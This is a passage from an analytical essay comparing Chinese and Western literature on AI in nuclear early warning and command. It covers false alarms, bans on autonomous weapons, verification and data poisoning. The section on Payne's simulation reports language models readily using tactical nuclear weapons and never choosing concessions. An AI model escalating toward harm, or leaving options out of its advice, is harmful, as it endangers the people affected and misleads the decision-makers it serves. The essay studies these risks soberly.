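The least dramatic proposals deal most directly with false alarms and over-trust. Jiang recommends that each country review its nuclear safeguards on its own and share the lessons it can discuss openly. Jiang's list includes testing, interpretable algorithms, parallel systems that prevent one failure from disabling everything, and kill switches. Ding and Jiang add well-trained staff who pay attention to small failures and rehearse for unexpected ones. In a warning centre, these rehearsals could include false alarms that the software presents with high confidence, which crews would otherwise almost never see.

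Parallel systems, like the two sensors in dual phenomenology, help only if they fail for different reasons.

Su and colleagues also mention a kill switch, an idea they borrow from commitments that technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A kill switch makes obvious sense for a weapon, but switching off a faulty warning model could leave the country without a working warning system in the middle of a crisis. Officers might not dare to use the switch unless an older system was running in parallel and they had practised with it.

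These authors agree most about unmanned nuclear weapons, which Long and Xu, Jiang, and Su and colleagues all want to prohibit in some form. Jiang would begin with a promise not to deploy them in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Su and colleagues believe no autonomous nuclear system is in operation yet, which probably makes a ban easier to accept. However, they note that Russia is reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. They add that a ban might have to cover vehicles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, since a government could otherwise call its vehicle conventional.

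Such a ban could prevent a disaster, but it would not make false warnings less likely. A false alarm is just as dangerous if the missiles launched in response come from silos with crews.

### Giving up launch on warning

Ding and Jiang suggest that China urge all nuclear powers to abandon launch on warning, because a false alarm or technical fault could otherwise lead to an accidental launch. Abandoning it addresses more of the risks than any rule about AI, because waiting for an explosion before retaliating protects against a false alarm whatever caused it. Jiang also reports that some Chinese experts think no first use simplifies NC3 and relieves time pressure.

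However, China appears to be acquiring the option it would ask others to give up. In 2020 Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the missile force, said that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. That option requires better warning, which Ding and Jiang recommend. Their two recommendations do not strictly contradict each other, because a country can use early warning to disperse its missiles or protect its leaders and still wait before firing. But an American planner would see the same satellites and radars whether China intended to wait or to fire on warning.

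The United States also keeps the option of launching on warning. Su and colleagues think recognizing the danger could create an opening for negotiation, but they find that states seem to be holding more firmly to these postures.

### What anyone could verify

Inspectors learned to inspect hardware such as missile launchers, nuclear material and test sites. Ding and Jiang explain that AI is harder to inspect because it is software that can be hidden on ordinary computers, developers change it often, and an inspector with full access might still not understand what a model had learned.

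Inspectors could also miss a forbidden model if the military ran it only during a crisis. If they visited a command centre on 12 randomly chosen days a year, they would have a little under a 30% chance of being there on at least one day of a ten-day crisis, and the military would probably not let them in during a crisis anyway.

Su and colleagues want governments to publish their strategies for AI in nuclear forces and adopt common safety standards, but offer no method for checking compliance. They present their proposals as practical first steps and doubt that governments could create a dedicated forum on AI and nuclear weapons under current conditions. Jiang admits that the measures in the 2025 paper fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances.

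A country can check advance notice of a launch against what its own satellites detect, and it can test a hotline every day. It might also notice if the other side began keeping warheads on its missiles. A promise not to poison data is much harder to check, because the victim may not discover the tampering for years and may never learn who did it.

Safeguards that a country adopts for its own protection don't need verification. China would be less likely to act on a false alarm if its officers could see each sensor's reading separately, even if the United States did nothing similar. The same is true of rehearsals, parallel systems and fail-safe reviews. Su and colleagues say the United States conducted a fail-safe review in 2022, and recommend that future reviews also examine failures of AI models.

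## How the Chinese and Western literatures differ

Chinese and Western experts recommend many of the same safeguards because they warn of many of the same dangers. Chinese authors read Western journals closely and take arguments from them, so the two groups often did not reach their conclusions separately. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

### Who borrows from whom

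According to Su and Yuan, Wen Lihao and Long Kun's 2020 list of nuclear uses for AI follows James Johnson's 2019 article, "The AI-cyber nexus", so where the two texts agree, they count as little more than one opinion.

Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao's borrowing is easier to trace because they give footnotes. They cite a 2019 article by Mark Fitzpatrick in the journal *Survival* for their claim that nuclear command systems in the United States and elsewhere increasingly rely on machine learning and expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists). A Chinese passage from 2021, almost certainly by Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing, makes the same claim in nearly the same words, so it may also come from Fitzpatrick. Someone who read all three could easily mistake this for three independent claims. Shanahan's findings also cast doubt on the claim.

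Ding and Jiang cite four sources, including Patricia Hardré's chapter on trust, when explaining why commanders will defer to machines, and all four are in English.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that an expert is four times more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. Hearing it from one expert raises the probability that it is true to 80%. Hearing it from a second expert who worked independently raises that to 94%, but if the second only repeated the first, it stays at 80%. Ding and Jiang presumably judged Fitzpatrick's claim before repeating it, so their agreement is some evidence for it, but less than a separate analysis would be. Footnotes can also make an independent view look borrowed, because authors sometimes look for a respectable source for what they already believe.

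The engineers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy provide more independent support. They worry about false alarms because they have studied how sunlight and hot objects look to a satellite, and they would have come across that problem without reading any Western strategist.

Examples of Western researchers adopting Chinese ideas are harder to find than the reverse. Western researchers mostly read Chinese texts to learn about Chinese thinking. For example, Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, quotes 2004 guidance for China's missile forces as evidence of when Beijing might threaten to use nuclear weapons. The joint study of cyber risks by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai institutes is an exception, because Chinese scholars helped write it.

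The best candidate for a Chinese contribution to theory is "composite strategic stability", the idea that stability between China and the United States depends on trade, political trust and personal contacts as well as weapons. Ding and Jiang find this framework rather loose. They list a 2014 article by the American Thomas Fingar and Fan Jishe among the studies that take this approach, so at least one American has taken part in the discussion. The discussion began before the current concern about AI.

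Chinese authors also dispute some of the Western work they read. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), reject the common comparison between AI and nuclear technology. They point out that nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories, while AI spreads through open-source code and has many more uses. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, though not always where it is, but nobody can say in advance what dangers AI will bring. They think the comparison comes naturally to scholars such as Michael Horowitz and Kenneth Payne because those scholars had long studied nuclear weapons. Still, they credit Johnson, among others, with noticing part of the problem.

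### Whose programmes the authors worry about

Su and Yuan concluded in 2023 that Chinese discussions of AI in nuclear command "remain focused on its competitors". Ding and Jiang's article, which came out of a Shanghai research project on AI in American nuclear forces, fits that description. It treats AI in American weapons as a threat to stability and AI in Chinese weapons as a response. Ding and Jiang fear that American developers will build the rivalry into their models, a concern that would apply equally to Chinese developers.

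While Chinese authors do blame the United States, some of the military analysts whom Su and Yuan translate treat it as a model. One complains that the Chinese army once developed its command systems as separate "chimneys" because it lacked an overall design, and recommends learning from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

Chinese authors also criticise their own country on related subjects. They complain of too little training data, too few top researchers and too much dependence on American technology. One scholar writes that China's position on controlling autonomous weapons is considerably ambiguous, and that this weakens its influence. Zhou Bo's warning about high nuclear readiness probably applies to China too. But none of these authors describes a mistake by China's warning system.

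Secrecy is the most likely reason Chinese authors don't discuss false alarms in China's own warning system. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are public, so authors in both countries can use them. No comparable Chinese case is public, and an officer who knew of one could hardly publish it. We can therefore infer little from this silence about how often such mistakes happen or how much the people who run the system worry about them.

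In *What is nuclear order?*, an English essay for foreign readers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jiang (2026) is more balanced about AI than in the article with Ding. Jiang writes that AI-powered sensors could make forces more transparent, reduce miscalculation and help governments communicate in a crisis, but could also expose hidden nuclear weapons. Jiang adds that military AI in general is speeding up decisions.

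The essay is less balanced in how it treats different countries. Jiang criticises Russia for signalling that it might use nuclear weapons over Ukraine, but most of the specific programmes Jiang objects to are American, including missile defence, the Starlink satellites and cyber operations inside other countries' networks. Jiang acknowledges that China has greatly strengthened its nuclear forces and is secretive about them, and that outsiders speculate about its intentions as a result, but reports that China considers their concerns misunderstandings and distortions. The essay mentions neither China's new silos nor its early warning counterstrike.

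American authors treat China in a similar way. Ford, who led arms control policy at the State Department in 2020, calls China's pledge of no first use "increasingly non-credible". Ford's main worry about submarines is that AI could help Russia and China find American ones, but the same passage adds that it might expose theirs just as quickly.

Ford writes much more openly about US plans than the Chinese authors do about China's. According to Ford, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff created a unit in 1982–83 that explored ways to jam Soviet command networks and inject signals into them in wartime. Ford assumes that such attacks are probably still an option and that AI may have made them easier. Ford also expects rival powers to sabotage each other's AI, possibly by poisoning its data. Ford and Craig Wiener have argued that the United States should set back its rivals' work on superintelligence.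 Chinese authors who fear American interference with China's nuclear command could cite Ford in support.

### Experiments with language models

The Chinese and Western literatures differ more in their evidence than in the dangers they describe. Western researchers have surveyed the public, run war games and tested whether people trust machines too much, in one case with participants in China. Chinese engineers also run experiments, on recognising missiles and suppressing false alarms, and Lora Saalman found from Chinese technical papers that their authors worried mainly about missed attacks. But Chinese strategists rely mostly on reasoning and other people's publications. One Chinese text translated by Su and Yuan says that a large body of research shows AI cannot be trusted with nuclear weapons, and that it might strike first if it saw a chance of winning. The quoted passage names none of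 this research.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), at King's College London, tested how three language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis by having them play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers or a ranking. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

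| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 cases per model, counting both sides of its game against itself. Gemini's 7% is therefore one case, in which it deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2's 14% is two cases, and in both, simulated accidents turned a less extreme choice into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

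The differences between models could easily be due to chance. Claude used tactical weapons 12 times out of 14 and GPT-5.2 nine times. If the two had the same underlying tendency, a gap at least that large would appear nearly 40% of the time. The evidence that all three models often used nuclear weapons is much stronger, at least for these models and scenarios.

The study's best-known figure is 95%, the share of games in which Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations. Press coverage reported this as the rate of nuclear use. The table implies that 32 of the 42 sides used tactical weapons, so at least one side used them in at least 16 of the 21 games, and possibly in all of them. At least one side could therefore have used them in 95% of games, but no single model used them at that rate.

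GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This result does not directly test the Chinese argument that lack of time encourages a first strike, because a deadline in these games limited the number of turns, and the model went through the same steps in each turn. It faced the prospect of losing before the game ended, rather than having only a few minutes to think. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

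The simulation did not reproduce the central problem of nuclear warning either, which is that a warning officer has to judge whether there is an attack at all. Its accidents were real attacks or threats that nobody had intended, so the opponent had to judge the motive behind them.

Ding and Jiang expect American systems to recommend attack because of a built-in hostility to China, but cite no test of this. The three models Payne tested, all made by American companies, escalated readily in a conflict between invented states. Hostility to China is therefore not needed to explain such behaviour, and a Chinese model might behave the same way. Chinese computer scientists have also begun to study this. *Nuclear Deployed*, published in 2025 by a team at Tsinghua University, tested language models on simulated decisions with catastrophic consequences.

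### Singer's objection

P. W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that studies like Payne's distract people from more likely dangers. Singer thinks no leader, elected or authoritarian, would let a machine make the most important decision of their life or follow its advice against their own judgement. He adds that militaries have little need for AI in nuclear strikes because they usually choose the targets in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for using AI in nuclear decisions.

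That study is useful evidence about what the military buys openly, but it would not include secret nuclear projects. A contract for recognising missiles in satellite data might not count as a nuclear decision either, although it could affect one.

Singer would rather researchers studied arms races, misperception and weapons that leave leaders less time to decide. Scores of projects, funded by millions of dollars in grants, have examined whether AI would start a nuclear war, but Singer does not show that this money would otherwise have gone to those subjects. The objection also applies better to the headlines than to Payne, who cites the growing use of language models in analysis and decision support as a reason for the study. A staff officer might ask a model to list a president's options. If the model left out every concession, as Payne's models did when choosing their own moves, the president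 might never hear of one. Payne did not test models as advisers, so this is only a possibility.

The objection hardly applies to the Chinese literature. Ding and Jiang mention an AI system launching an unnecessary attack, but like most Chinese strategists, they write much more about people acting on bad information. They also devote half of their analysis of stability to arms races, one of the subjects Singer wants researchers to study.

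Singer thinks a leader is very unlikely to consult an AI about a nuclear strike. Ford disagrees and thinks leaders will increasingly use AI to support such decisions. Ford also thinks this could help, because in the few minutes available AI could adapt the prepared plans to spare certain targets and estimate how many civilians a strike would kill.

This would be valuable if the attack were real, but it would not help the president find out whether it was. More precise options might also make it easier to order a strike in response to a false alarm. Ford also sees some logic in letting AI choose and fire at targets by itself once an all-out nuclear war has begun, to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible before they are used. Ford admits that this would hardly be consistent with the Biden-Xi statement on human control.

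### Those who expect little change

Su and Yuan found that Chinese experts are generally confident that nuclear stability will last. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) are confident because they expect enough weapons to survive an attack and get through missile defences to inflict devastating retaliation. Cai and Dai (2022) make the same argument for the short term.

This argument explains why no government would choose to start a nuclear war. It says much less about a government that believes someone else has already started one. The two cases can be written as separate parts of the yearly risk:

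$$R = D + F \times L$$

Here $D$ is the chance that a state deliberately starts a nuclear war in a given year, $F$ is the average number of false alarms that reach its leaders in a year, and $L$ is the chance that they launch because of one. Jia and Wang give good reasons to think AI will not raise $D$ much. But if one false alarm reached the leaders every 50 years and they had a 1% chance of launching in response, false alarms would cause a nuclear war about once in 5,000 years, even if $D$ were zero.

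Jia and Wang could reply that leaders with survivable weapons can wait, which reduces $L$. That is true if the leaders do wait, but a country that plans to launch on warning may not. In 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union each had far more nuclear weapons than a first strike could destroy, yet much still depended on what Petrov told his superiors. Cai and Dai recognise part of the problem when they also warn that false signals and altered data could lead to misjudgement, but their confidence in deterrence does not address that risk.

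Singer also expects AI to have little effect on nuclear command itself, but Singer's argument depends on leaders refusing to give up control, while Jia and Wang's depends on weapons surviving an attack. Jia and Wang argue that survivable weapons limit what AI can do to stability. In Horowitz's account, survivability influences how governments choose to use AI, so a government that began to doubt its weapons would survive could make AI more dangerous even if the technology stayed the same.

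Western optimists expect a wider range of benefits than Chinese optimists do. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) lists several of their proposals. Vincent Boulanin suggested in 2019 that better models could detect threats more reliably and so avoid technical failures like those of the past. This is close to the Chinese hope of filtering out false alarms. Others want to use AI to train leaders for crises, to explore what an adversary might consider a red line, or to check compliance with arms control agreements.

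Zatsepina, who studies Russia, doubts these benefits, arguing that they all require transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rival nuclear powers seldom have. This is a strong objection to using AI in diplomacy or arms control, but a weaker one to using it for better warning, because a country can improve its own false-alarm filter without other countries' trust or agreement.

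Zatsepina's more original argument is that states mean different things by deterrence, so AI systems built on one country's assumptions may misread another's signals. Russian doctrine, for instance, combines military and non-military pressure in peacetime as well as war. A Western model might mistake pressure meant to deter for preparation to attack. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI. It could also apply to China. An American model trained to treat loaded silos and new warning satellites as signs of a planned first strike would misread them if China intended only to retaliate.

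Ford, like Jia and Wang, expects AI to matter most in conventional war. Jia and Wang conclude from this that nuclear stability is fairly safe. Ford concludes nearly the opposite, because a conventional war between nuclear powers can become a nuclear one. An AI system that picks targets to win the conventional war might choose a command post that also controls nuclear missiles, and the other side's leaders might fear for their nuclear forces. They would then have more reason to believe a false alarm.
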